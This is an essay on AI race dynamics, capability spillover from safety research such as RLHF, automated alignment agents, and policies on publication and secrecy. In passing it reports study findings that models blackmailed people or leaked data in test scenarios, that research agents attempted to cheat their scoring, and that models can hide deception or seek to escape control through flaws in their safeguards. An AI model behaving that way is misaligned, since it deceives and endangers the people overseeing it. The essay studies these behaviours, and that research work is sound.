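At moderate risk, pacing can last only if the delay is below some limit, and that limit rises with the risk. In the paper's example, which uses illustrative profit figures and assumes a constant risk whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, multiplying the risk by 1.5 lets the agreement survive a delay about seven times as long. If the risk is high enough, pacing can last at any delay. But both companies racing from the start is also stable at every delay, so openness cannot create an agreement, though it can help protect an existing one.

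The two models give different results on secrecy because they describe different situations. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, each state chooses its level of safety once and nobody can respond, so information changes only how hard each side thinks it must compete. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the companies keep reacting to each other, and information lets one punish the other for cheating. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledged that information would play a different role where agreements are possible.

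Two companies that agree on a pace of development each need to know whether the other is exceeding it. They could learn this from embedded evaluators (outside assessors working inside each company), who would see unreleased work without revealing either company's exact position to anyone else.

Faster monitoring can backfire between rivals who barely trust each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), stopping is permanent, and each company suspects that the other may never stop. They could both stop on an agreed date, but if each can quickly find out whether the other has stopped, each prefers to wait for proof. If they can find out even faster, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival will soon follow.

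Suppose each company in the paper's example thinks there is only an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. If the example's unit of time is a year, stopping on an agreed date works when news takes more than about 28 months on average to arrive, and stopping first becomes worthwhile when it takes less than about 7 months. Between those two delays, the companies race until a disaster happens. This gap disappears once each company thinks the chance is above about 12%, so it is a weak argument against monitoring companies that have some trust in each other.

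### Evaluations, risk reports and announcements

Published capability evaluations mostly reveal how far along each developer is. If a small lead is decisive, the scores that put Anthropic and OpenAI so close together are dangerous news. The American government's finding that DeepSeek V4 was well behind gives the leading companies less reason to fear that an open-weight developer will soon overtake them. But estimates of that gap vary, and a worried government may plan for the smallest estimate.

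Most public scores also cover only released models, while cheating on an agreed pace would happen inside the company. Risk reports, which describe a model's dangers and the safeguards against them, can help if they cover unreleased models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a report in May 2026 on the risks from AI agents that companies were using internally in February and March. The delay was at least seven weeks, which at g = 0.5 would let a cheating company gain a lead of three or four weeks. If a company reports on a model only when it releases it, rivals have to wait longer for the information.

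Announcements of breakthroughs are less reliable, because a company seeking investment has reason to sound further ahead than it is. Like Khrushchev's boast, a claim that nobody can check may make rivals hurry to close a gap that doesn't exist. Emery and colleagues pointed out that demonstrations bring prestige and attention, which companies may need to raise money, but also help competitors. An announcement that shows which approach worked could also make the race more decisive, because rivals would then compete on resources instead of searching for ideas.

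### When showing the danger helps

A demonstration of danger can make rivals cautious by convincing them that the risk is higher than they thought. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a higher risk makes pacing easier to sustain and can make endless racing unstable, because a disaster ruins both companies, whichever causes it.

How a rival reacts to evidence of a danger depends largely on who the danger threatens. Evidence that a training method produces models that deceive their developers is a warning to anyone using the method. If a model is shown to be able to break into computer networks, the networks' owners are warned, but a government that wants to break into them may see a reason to build the same thing. Demonstrating an ability like this is most likely to speed up a rival that didn't know the ability was within reach, or that learns it is only slightly behind.

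Rivals must also believe that slowing down would make them safer. In a variation of the model in *Racing to Ruin*, existing AI models stay dangerous after development stops. A company then weighs the benefit of a more capable model against the danger it would add, and a company that is already likely to be ruined has less to lose by going on. Suppose the next step adds one percentage point to the yearly risk of disaster, and the company discounts future profits by 10% a year. If the existing risk is 10% a year, the added risk reduces the company's expected future profits by about 5%. If the existing risk is 40%, it reduces them by only about 2%.

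Showing that today's models are dangerous could therefore encourage racing, if rivals conclude that the damage is already done. They are more likely to slow down if they see that the next models would be much more dangerous and that a delay would give safety research time to catch up.

Some rivals may not need much more convincing that a joint slowdown would be good. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. For such companies, a way to check that the others had slowed down would probably matter more than another alarming test result.

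## How safety research makes models more capable

Publishing safety research can shrink a developer's lead because of capability spillover, the gain in capabilities that comes from work meant to improve safety. Training a model to follow instructions also makes it more useful, so it sells better and earns money to build larger models. Tools that show why a model lies may also show why it makes arithmetic mistakes, which helps its developer fix them. Researchers who study scalable oversight look for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge well. Any method that reliably distinguishes good answers from bad ones can also be used to train models to give better answers.

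### RLHF, from alignment research to ChatGPT

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI from 2017, explained his reasons in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people rate its actions and train it to act in ways they rate highly. He expected simple versions to have problems, because people cannot evaluate everything a very capable system does, and because a system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. But the proposed fixes, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, also rely on learning from expensive human judgements. Most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought this kind of training was impractical, so he tried to show that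 it could work.

The first experiments trained simulated robots and players of Atari games. OpenAI then applied the method to language models, and by 2022 it was using RLHF on GPT-3, a model that had learned to predict the next word of internet text. A model like this may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT in three steps:

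1. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer.
3. The model from the first step answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the weights to raise the scores. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from where it had started.

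The reward model gives each answer a score, r. For two answers A and B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is:

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers A is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the contractors' rankings. The reward model can then score answers in place of the contractors, including far more than they could read.

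The contractors preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT, which had 1.3 billion weights, to those from the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time when both models were the same size. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power needed for GPT-3. InstructGPT also improved on safety. On tasks where the answer should use only the information in the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

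These comparisons measure which answers people liked on prompts from OpenAI's customers, not whether the small model knew more or could solve harder problems. RLHF made the model worse on some tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss that the researchers called an "alignment tax" and mostly removed by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text. RLHF mainly made existing abilities easier to use, but for a company that can be worth as much as new ones. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. InstructGPT also followed bad instructions, and when the researchers asked for toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

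In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, faster growth than any consumer app before it.

### Did RLHF do more harm than good?

Christiano wrote his essay soon afterwards, in answer to people who thought that RLHF had hastened dangerous AI. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by only a few days. He argued that safety researchers were a small part of the field, and that commercial developers would have adopted RLHF anyway once it affected their profits. The work also gave alignment researchers a working method whose failures they could study, he argued, and technical components for more ambitious methods. He also thought that keeping AI unhelpful would only postpone progress, since people would underestimate what models could do and then increase investment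 more suddenly when they found out.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was nearly the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He compared its effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI and estimated that it had brought powerful AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano accepted that the investment figure was possible, since it was only 2–5% of yearly AI investment as Habryka broadly defined it. But he estimated the effect of ChatGPT's release at one to four weeks, and thought it came mostly from the free, convenient chat interface and from the public not having noticed how good the underlying models had become.

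Christiano and Habryka mainly disagreed about how well a chatbot would have done without RLHF. OpenAI had trained one version of GPT-3.5 to imitate highly rated answers and the next with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano thought the second version was better, but only modestly. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's first Bing chatbot, which apparently did not use RLHF and was so aggressive towards users that he doubted it could succeed as a product. Christiano replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly. Neither case isolates the effect of RLHF, because the models may also have differed in their other training data.

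Another commenter argued that the safety researchers' work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they would not have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that any harm must be weighed against the benefits. But his own argument that others would have developed RLHF limits both the harm and the benefits. If he is right, the early work gave companies a useful product somewhat sooner and gave alignment researchers a head start of about the same length. Whether it was worthwhile depends on what the alignment researchers did with that time, which none of the estimates measures.

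Even the highest of these estimates is under four months. That would be a large share of a leader's advantage over its rivals, but OpenAI was the leader here and also benefited. The main harm was that everyone had less time to prepare.

### Interpretability

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model, such as which internal patterns are active when it gives a false answer. In 2023 one of its supporters warned on LessWrong that if the field succeeded, it would probably produce serious capability improvements by accident before it made AI safe. The supporter argued that researchers should then stop publishing and share findings only with people who had promised not to use them to advance capabilities. Others in the discussion worried that as models became more expensive, developers would find it harder to improve them by trial and error and turn to interpretability for ideas.

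One reader objected that secrecy would ruin the research, because software tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix them. He would prefer a world where capabilities were six months further ahead but any developer could look inside its own models.

At the time there was little evidence of spillover. One participant knew of only two papers in which interpretability had improved language models, both from the same laboratory. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026) provides a more recent example. It describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to fix misbehaviour in other models. To reduce sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users when they are wrong, agents used activation steering, which pushed the model away from flattering answers by changing its internal representations as it wrote. They then trained the model on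 the better answers it produced.

The experiment shows that manipulating a model's internals can produce better training data. The experiment improved a safety property, which is not spillover, but a developer could try the same technique to get more careful reasoning or better code. The public evidence that interpretability has made leading models more capable is still much weaker than the evidence that RLHF has, though a company that found such an improvement would have good reason to keep it secret.

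### Measuring the overlap

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how strongly scores on safety benchmarks correlate with general capability. The title means presenting capability gains as progress on safety. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and found the weighted combination that varied most between models. They used this combination, which captured about 71% of the variation, as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and calculated how well the two rankings matched, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order).

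| Benchmark | A higher score means the model is better at | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used to study scalable oversight) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising what is right in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people like | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups equally | 0.33 |
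| GCG | Resisting attacks that try to bypass its safeguards | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Not knowing things useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability, so a company could raise its scores on them just by training a larger model. The correlation also depends on the metric. For calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, one common measure had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy and another had 0.20.

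A high correlation means that more capable models do better on the safety test. That alone does not prove spillover, in which safety research makes models more capable. Ren and colleagues did connect correlation to spillover for scalable oversight. Researchers in that field often test their methods by whether a model answers difficult questions more accurately, so a successful method is likely to improve capabilities too.

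A developer can measure spillover directly by training two copies of a model, one with a safety method and one without, and comparing their scores on capability tests. This comparison does not measure gains that come through sales and investment, which were the main issue in the dispute over RLHF.

Later studies have mostly found weaker links between safety and capability, partly because they tested behaviour more than knowledge. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general ability. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's lives, Claude Opus 4.8's capability score was 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, but its average safety score was 0.09 lower.

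In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one benchmark, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Overall accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a standard test of knowledge. Accuracy on harmless records had a correlation of only 0.16, down from 0.85 when the researchers had tested just nine models. Among 21 models, the more capable ones tended to blackmail people or leak information more often in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety). That figure is also tentative, given how much the other result changed as the sample grew.

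Some safety properties, such as resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards) and to sycophancy, do not improve as models become more capable, so a developer cannot rely on the next model to improve them. Research on these properties is therefore less likely to be capability research labeled as safety research, though it can still make a product more attractive.

### Nielsen's dilemma

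The physicist Michael Nielsen drew a bleaker conclusion from the history of RLHF, arguing that most practical alignment work is capability work and speeds up AI considerably. He argued that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot notorious for its offensive posts in 2016, newspapers would still give AI only minor mentions. Nielsen compared alignment techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb explodes. Nobody would build bombs that went off at random, so without those systems there would be no nuclear threat. In his view, alignment similarly makes AI attractive to customers, investors and governments.

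This creates a dilemma for anyone who thinks superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. They can do practical alignment work, because nobody can build safe systems without it, or they can refuse, because the work may barely improve the odds of a good outcome while hastening one that will probably be bad. Nielsen argued that someone who takes the danger seriously has reason to regret either choice, but he did not tell researchers to stop.

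The seriousness of the dilemma depends on how much the research reduces risk and how much it speeds up AI. Suppose that losing a week of preparation raises the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. A project that brings powerful AI forward by a week is then worthwhile only if its safety benefits lower the chance by more than that. The project is probably not worthwhile if it fixes a problem that will disappear in larger models anyway, but it could be very worthwhile if it produces a method for detecting deception in systems more capable than people.

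Declining to do safety research that also advances capabilities delays those advances less if others will do the same work. Marius Hobbhahn and Tilman Räuker estimated that only about 1 in 100 AI papers dealt with safety in 2021. They considered several positions on acceleration, from avoiding all of it to accepting it as a side effect or seeking control of the leading technology, and found none clearly best. Other developers push capabilities forward regardless, so the case for avoiding acceleration is weaker than it would be if everyone in AI worked on alignment. By this reasoning, safety researchers add little acceleration when they do work that companies are about to do themselves, and they should be most careful with methods that would be commercially valuable but that no company is pursuing yet.

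### Speeding up the capabilities that alignment needs

*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* (2026) found that little safety research needed the most capable models, although leaders of AI companies have sometimes defended capability research on the grounds that safety research needs them. The study used an AI model to classify 477 papers and posts published between 2019 and 2025. Only 13, or 2.7%, needed a frontier model for their main result. Stronger models helped with another 33%, and the remaining 64% used weaker models or none. Among the most cited quarter, the share that needed frontier models was still only 7%. A developer that paused its most advanced training could therefore have continued most of this research.

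People did most of that work, but more capable models matter more if AI systems are to do the research themselves. In 2026 the safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny argued that an AI system taking over alignment research would need to be trustworthy, good at AI research, and good at conceptual questions that experiments can't easily settle. They also thought the handover would be safer with less capable systems, so they suggested speeding up the skills that alignment needs while raising general capability as little as possible. Wei Dai, who also writes on AI safety, proposed making models better at strategy so that they could help arrange a pause, but warned that this could make things worse.

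A critic on LessWrong doubted that anyone could separate the skills needed for alignment research from a model's other capabilities. Models reason poorly about vague problems and are unreliable when nobody can check the answer. This holds back both alignment and capability research, so a technique that helps with one may also help with the other. The critic's example was the instruction "let's think step by step", which seemed a harmless way to get better answers but helped lead to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Faster progress would also leave less time for projects that better models cannot speed up much, such as winning political support for a pause. The critic would rather work on trustworthiness directly, because a model that is brilliant at alignment research is of little use if nobody can trust its results.

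A researcher who builds such training data replied that narrow improvements are possible. Someone could teach a model Ainu, a language with very few speakers, without making it much better at debating ethics in English. Training it in moral philosophy might likewise do little to help it design AI systems. Companies already spend so much on coding and AI research that outsiders can add little, while hardly anyone works on philosophy. The researcher was more worried about skills that companies are not trying to teach but could help an AI system escape human control, such as finding flaws in its safeguards.

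The Ainu example supports accelerating narrow, neglected skills. It is less convincing for general conceptual reasoning, which is useful for many things, including AI research. The critic was willing to reconsider if someone could show that a narrow ability had improved without a method that others could reuse. A developer could test part of this by training a model on philosophy and checking whether it also got better at designing AI experiments.

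### AI agents as alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested how well AI agents can already do alignment research. It covered ten kinds of misbehaviour that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy and inventing facts. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes and submitted the result for scoring. It then tried again, using what it and the other agents had learned. The agents could not train the small model on their own answers or those of any stronger model.

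The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.9, for example, closes 75% of the gap to 1.0. The overall result was the geometric mean of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks, so it fell to zero if any benchmark failed to improve. The agents also had to avoid significant losses on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

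The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. They also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced researchers averaged 20%. This comparison overstates the agents' lead, because Anthropic also reported that the agents' method beat the best human proposal by only 20%. The researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers. Monitoring caught attempts to cheat in 2.4% of the agents' runs.

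In a further test, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours they closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. If results like this hold for other kinds of misbehaviour, a leader could do some of its safety work in days and give up less of its lead. The results so far cover only failures that researchers already know how to measure, and Anthropic did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training.

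An agent that proposes a change, trains a model and keeps whatever raises the score can work on coding as well as on safety problems such as deception. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tested agents on capability training and found that they could already beat expert teams on narrow targets, such as getting a model to use software tools correctly, while using far less computing power. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, an earlier experiment, had agents look for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its supervisor. For about $18,000, they recovered 97% of the performance that weak supervision would otherwise have lost. Such methods are useful for overseeing AI systems whose work people cannot judge, but they also make it possible to train more capable models without better data.

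Agents may help capability research more than safety research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that safety could be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. An agent can tell within an hour whether a model has become better at mathematics, but no existing test can establish that a model would never deceive its developers when it mattered. This advantage is smaller for capability research that has no clear score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found preliminary evidence in July that agents could not yet do such work on their own.

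The most ambitious plans would have each generation of AI systems align the next. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a programme in which people and AI agents research how to align a slightly more capable successor, then estimate the probability that it is not scheming against them. The agents take over more of the research with each generation. For this to work, the first generation must be trustworthy, each step in capability must be small, and people must be able to recognise when the agents' safety estimate is wrong. Recognising such an error is much harder than checking a benchmark score.

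Anthropic has published the software that runs its AI research agents so that other developers can align their own models. For now, these agents are best at problems with a clear score, which are common in capability research. A rival could replace the deception benchmarks with coding tests and use much of the same software to make its models more capable.

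## Deciding what to publish, and how long a secret lasts

A researcher who finds something that helps with both safety and capabilities can publish it, share it with a few people, or keep it private. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that a laboratory can release a secret later but cannot take back a paper, so an unsure laboratory has some reason to wait. But while it waits, nobody else can use or check the work.

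### The ratio rule

One rule that researchers have discussed on LessWrong is to publish a finding if it helps alignment more, relative to capabilities, than the average piece of future research will. The rule is based on a model in which somebody builds a very powerful AI once capability research reaches a certain total, and the AI is safe only if alignment research has reached its own required total by then.

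Suppose the powerful AI is C units of capability research away, and the world produces r units of alignment research for each unit of capability research. Alignment research will then grow by r × C before the AI arrives. If someone publishes a finding that adds a units of alignment and c units of capability, the growth becomes:

a + r × (C − c)

Publishing a paper helps if a / c is greater than r. For example, if C is 1,000 and r is 0.1, the world is on course to produce 100 units of alignment research. A paper that adds 2 units of alignment and 10 of capability raises the total to 2 + 0.1 × 990 = 101. The paper helps even though it adds five times as much to capabilities as to alignment, because average research adds ten times as much. By this rule, almost any work with some alignment benefit is worth publishing, since so much other research, such as chip design, has none.

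The rule assumes that one unit of alignment research is as good as any other and that nobody knows how many are needed. The paper in the example makes a difference only if the required total lies between 100 and 101. If researchers were sure that it was 300, then 101 would be no better than 100. One commenter proposed a stricter test, to publish only if the finding completes a larger fraction of the remaining alignment work than of the remaining capability work. If 300 units are needed, the paper fails this test because it completes 0.7% of the alignment work and 1% of the capability work.

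A productive laboratory must also include its own future papers when it estimates the world's average ratio. If those papers will raise the average from 0.10 to 0.12, a paper with a ratio of 0.11 will lower it, even though 0.11 is above the average for everyone else's research.

In practice, nobody can measure these units. Researchers want to believe that their work does more good than harm, and when the effects are this vague, they can usually find a way to conclude that it does.

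### Work that more people cannot speed up

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI alignment, argues that research can advance alignment more than capabilities and still do harm on balance. In his illustration, aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of these in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four projects that each take 25 years because every step depends on the one before. The four projects can run at the same time, but adding researchers can't shorten them.

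If AGI is 26 years away, the four slow projects will finish with one year to spare. Suppose a finding completes all 900 person-years of shareable work at once but brings AGI two years closer. It completes 90% of the alignment work and, if capabilities advance steadily, only about 8% of the remaining capability work, so it easily passes both versions of the ratio rule. But AGI now arrives in 24 years, one year before the slow projects finish. If the researcher withholds the finding, 180 people can do the same 900 person-years of work while the slow projects continue, and all the alignment work will be finished before AGI arrives.

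More generally, let T be the number of years until AGI and S the length of the slowest chain of research. If a finding brings AGI forward by d years and shortens the chain by s years, alignment can be ready in time only if:

T − d ≥ S − s

If AGI is 26 years away (T) and the chain of alignment research needs 25 years (S), publishing a finding is safe only if it brings AGI closer by at most one year more than it shortens the chain. If AGI is 40 years away, losing two years does no harm, and the ratio rule gives the right answer. If AGI is 15 years away, the chain will not finish in time whether or not the researcher publishes.

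The answer is less clear when T is uncertain. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 50 years from now. The chance of having at least 25 years is 62.5%, and publishing lowers it to 57.5%. If other people are certain to do the 900 person-years of work in time, withholding the finding is better by five percentage points. But if there is only an 80% chance that they will, withholding gives a 50% chance of success, and publishing is better. The two choices are equal when the chance that others do the work in time is 92%.

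Soares's objection therefore depends on his view that slow, sequential work holds alignment back. He expects work that needs new concepts to be like this, and compares it to the development of general relativity. He expects it less of work that observes how existing models behave. He is more willing to accept some risk that theoretical research will advance capabilities, because it also advances the slow part of alignment. No one has measured how long the slow part takes. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* reports that when MIRI polled most of its researchers in late 2023, their median forecast for AGI was nine years. On that forecast, finishing a 25-year chain of work before AGI would require a long halt to AI development, or AI systems that could do the slow work much faster than people.

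### Work that nobody reads

Other alignment researchers reply that hidden work does little for safety. Unless the person who did the work also builds the first AGI, whoever builds it has to know about the work to use it. Other people also have to find its mistakes and build on it, and a field that hides its results will struggle to recruit them.

One alignment theorist thinks most theoretical work needs no special secrecy, because hardly anyone reads it. Engineers have learned that most clever ideas fail in practice, so they wait for an impressive demonstration. The theorist guessed that publishing 95% of the insights behind a new method would lead strangers to build it only about 10% sooner, and that publishing all of them without a demonstration would lead strangers to build it about 20% sooner. On this view, researchers can publish most theory but should withhold anything that would immediately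 make models much more capable.

Critics pointed out that the few people working on the next big advance do search obscure papers. A researcher who publishes each harmless-looking step may also discover the danger only at the last one, after the earlier steps are already public. And if nobody reads the work, it can't help anyone build safer AI.

### What laboratories have tried

In 2018 MIRI adopted a "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, under which most results stayed inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release them. MIRI's *2018 Update* explained that some discoveries might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors in a calculation. It makes answers more trustworthy without making computers faster, so there is no reason to hide it. Others might resemble probability theory, which cannot recognise a cat in a photograph but helped researchers invent the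 methods that can. MIRI could not predict which kind its basic research would produce, so it preferred long delays before publishing. Its researchers also reported thinking more freely in closed sessions, where they did not have to worry about what each idea might lead to.

The main research programme under this policy looked for a foundation for AI that did not depend on today's training methods. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", and that he did not know whether the fault lay in the theory, the execution or the difficulty of the problem. Some staff left. MIRI published a few results from other projects but kept most of that work private too, and in 2023 it began to put policy and public communication ahead of research. Secrecy kept outsiders from looking for flaws in the theory and still keeps them from learning which approaches did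 not work, though it may not have caused the failure.

Conjecture, an AI safety company founded by Connor Leahy, has an *Internal Infohazard Policy* that labels each project secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project, while a private one can be shared with chosen groups, such as another safety organisation. A coordinator, originally Leahy, knows every secret and settles disputes. Before a private project becomes public, all its members must agree, along with a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Anyone who leaks on purpose, including an executive, loses their job. Staff may not even reveal that Conjecture uses a published technique to train models faster, since this would draw attention to the technique.

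Conjecture explained the lists with arithmetic. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.95 to the power of 30, or 21%. Even at 99% each, it is only 74%. At 95% each, telling five people instead of 30 raises the chance from 21% to 77%.

Conjecture published the policy partly so that others would copy it. Many organisations supported it in conversation, but *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* reports that Conjecture said none had publicly committed to anything similar. The company later moved from interpretability to designing AI that reasons more like people. Leahy led it until 2026 and, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, is now US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on AI extinction risk. Like MIRI, he has turned from confidential research to public persuasion.

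Soares has also suggested a closed network of trusted researchers from different organisations. Conjecture's "private" label allowed for something like this on a small scale. Large companies have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but their 2025 sharing agreement seems to cover threats and vulnerabilities more than alignment methods. A closed network would also exclude some researchers. *Has private AGI research made independent safety research ineffective already?* argued that independent researchers can do little useful work safely unless a safety laboratory lets them into its private discussions.

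In a staged release, a developer publishes weaker versions of a model first and watches how people use them. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published four versions over about nine months, and released the largest after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave OpenAI time to observe, but it could not stop other people from building the same thing. Two recent graduates had already trained and published their own version before OpenAI released the largest one.

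Wasil and colleagues propose that each laboratory set up a review board to consider catastrophic risks before the laboratory publishes a finding or shares a model. Researchers would store unpublished findings in private repositories that record the date. This could let them prove later that they were first, which would remove one reason to publish quickly.

Google DeepMind tightened its publishing rules for commercial reasons. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation* (2025) cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report, based on interviews with seven current and former scientists, that the company had made publishing harder. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, and "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months. One researcher said they could not imagine the company now releasing its papers on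 the transformer, the design behind modern language models, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Former staff said the company had also held back work that made Google's models look weak or exposed flaws in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

According to Joshua Berkowitz's *Shifting tides*, DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year and that the rules saved researchers from wasting effort on papers it would not release. It has also kept publishing safety work, including a long paper on its approach to AGI safety. Still, a six-month delay is long compared with the gaps between the top companies, which may be only about a month. The closest competitors could train and release several models before they read about a safety method in a delayed paper.

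Publication practice varies elsewhere. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post based partly on conversations with staff, quotes a former OpenAI employee who wrote that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. An OpenAI researcher said most of the company's work on extinction-level risks is published, but another former employee had met resistance to publishing research that drew attention to those risks. Two Anthropic researchers said the company largely lets people publish safety work, though they weigh its usefulness against the effort and risk. These accounts come from a few people, so they are weak evidence about how much each company withholds.

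### The case for publishing openly

Secrecy keeps safety methods from careless developers, who might have adopted one that was cheap to use. It also forces each careful company to solve the same problem separately. If a method takes ten researchers a year to develop, five companies that each develop it in secret spend a total of 50 person-years instead of 10.

Secrecy can also slow down the sequential research that Soares worries about. Suppose a problem takes five steps of five years each. If the first group to finish a step publishes it, any researcher can begin the next one. If the group keeps it secret, only that group can continue, and if it runs out of money or ideas, someone else has to start from the beginning. Publishing might bring AGI forward by a year but save five years of sequential research, which would leave more time for alignment than secrecy would.

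Open criticism also finds mistakes. Cryptographers trust a code only after many people have tried and failed to break it. Goldwasser (2026) argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The case for outside testing may be even stronger in alignment than in cryptography, because an alignment method can appear to work when the model has learned to hide its bad behaviour. A developer that tests its own secret method might miss a weakness that outsiders would find quickly.

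Secrecy is also easy to abuse. A company might hide a safety method because it would help rivals build more capable models, or because being the only safe company attracts customers. It might also hide a method it finds too expensive, to avoid questions about why it isn't using it. Outsiders can't tell these motives apart. The post on closed-door research compares this to the self-driving car industry, where a 2025 interview study found that companies treated knowledge about crashes as a competitive advantage.

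Withholding safety research may do little to slow capabilities, since companies can often find the same improvements themselves. A safety idea is less likely to be rediscovered if few people are looking for it. In that case, publishing lets rivals reach a capability slightly sooner, but it also gives them a safety method they might never have found.

This argument is weaker for findings whose harm is immediate. Publishing a working jailbreak for a model already released helps attackers before the developer can fix it, and publishing a recipe for training any model twice as fast helps every developer. Even supporters of openness usually make exceptions for these. For most other safety research, publication seems the better default, with a short delay when someone can name a specific danger the delay would reduce.

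### How secrets get out

Withholding a finding helps only for as long as others do not have it. Suppose leaks and rediscovery can each happen at any time, with an average wait of 24 months for a leak and six months for rediscovery. The secret then lasts, on average:

1 / (1/24 + 1/6) = 4.8 months

If others would rediscover an idea in six months on average, even perfect security would keep it secret for only six months on average. If rediscovery took five years on average, perfect security would extend the secret from about 17 months to 60. Strict secrecy is therefore most useful for ideas that nobody else is likely to have soon.

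Theft can end a secret without its owner knowing. A government that steals a research result has no reason to publish it, so the finding may reach only one rival. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union details of the American atomic bomb, and the Soviets tested a close copy in 1949, four years after the first American test. Most safety research is probably not worth stealing, but model weights are, as are secrets that would make models much more capable.

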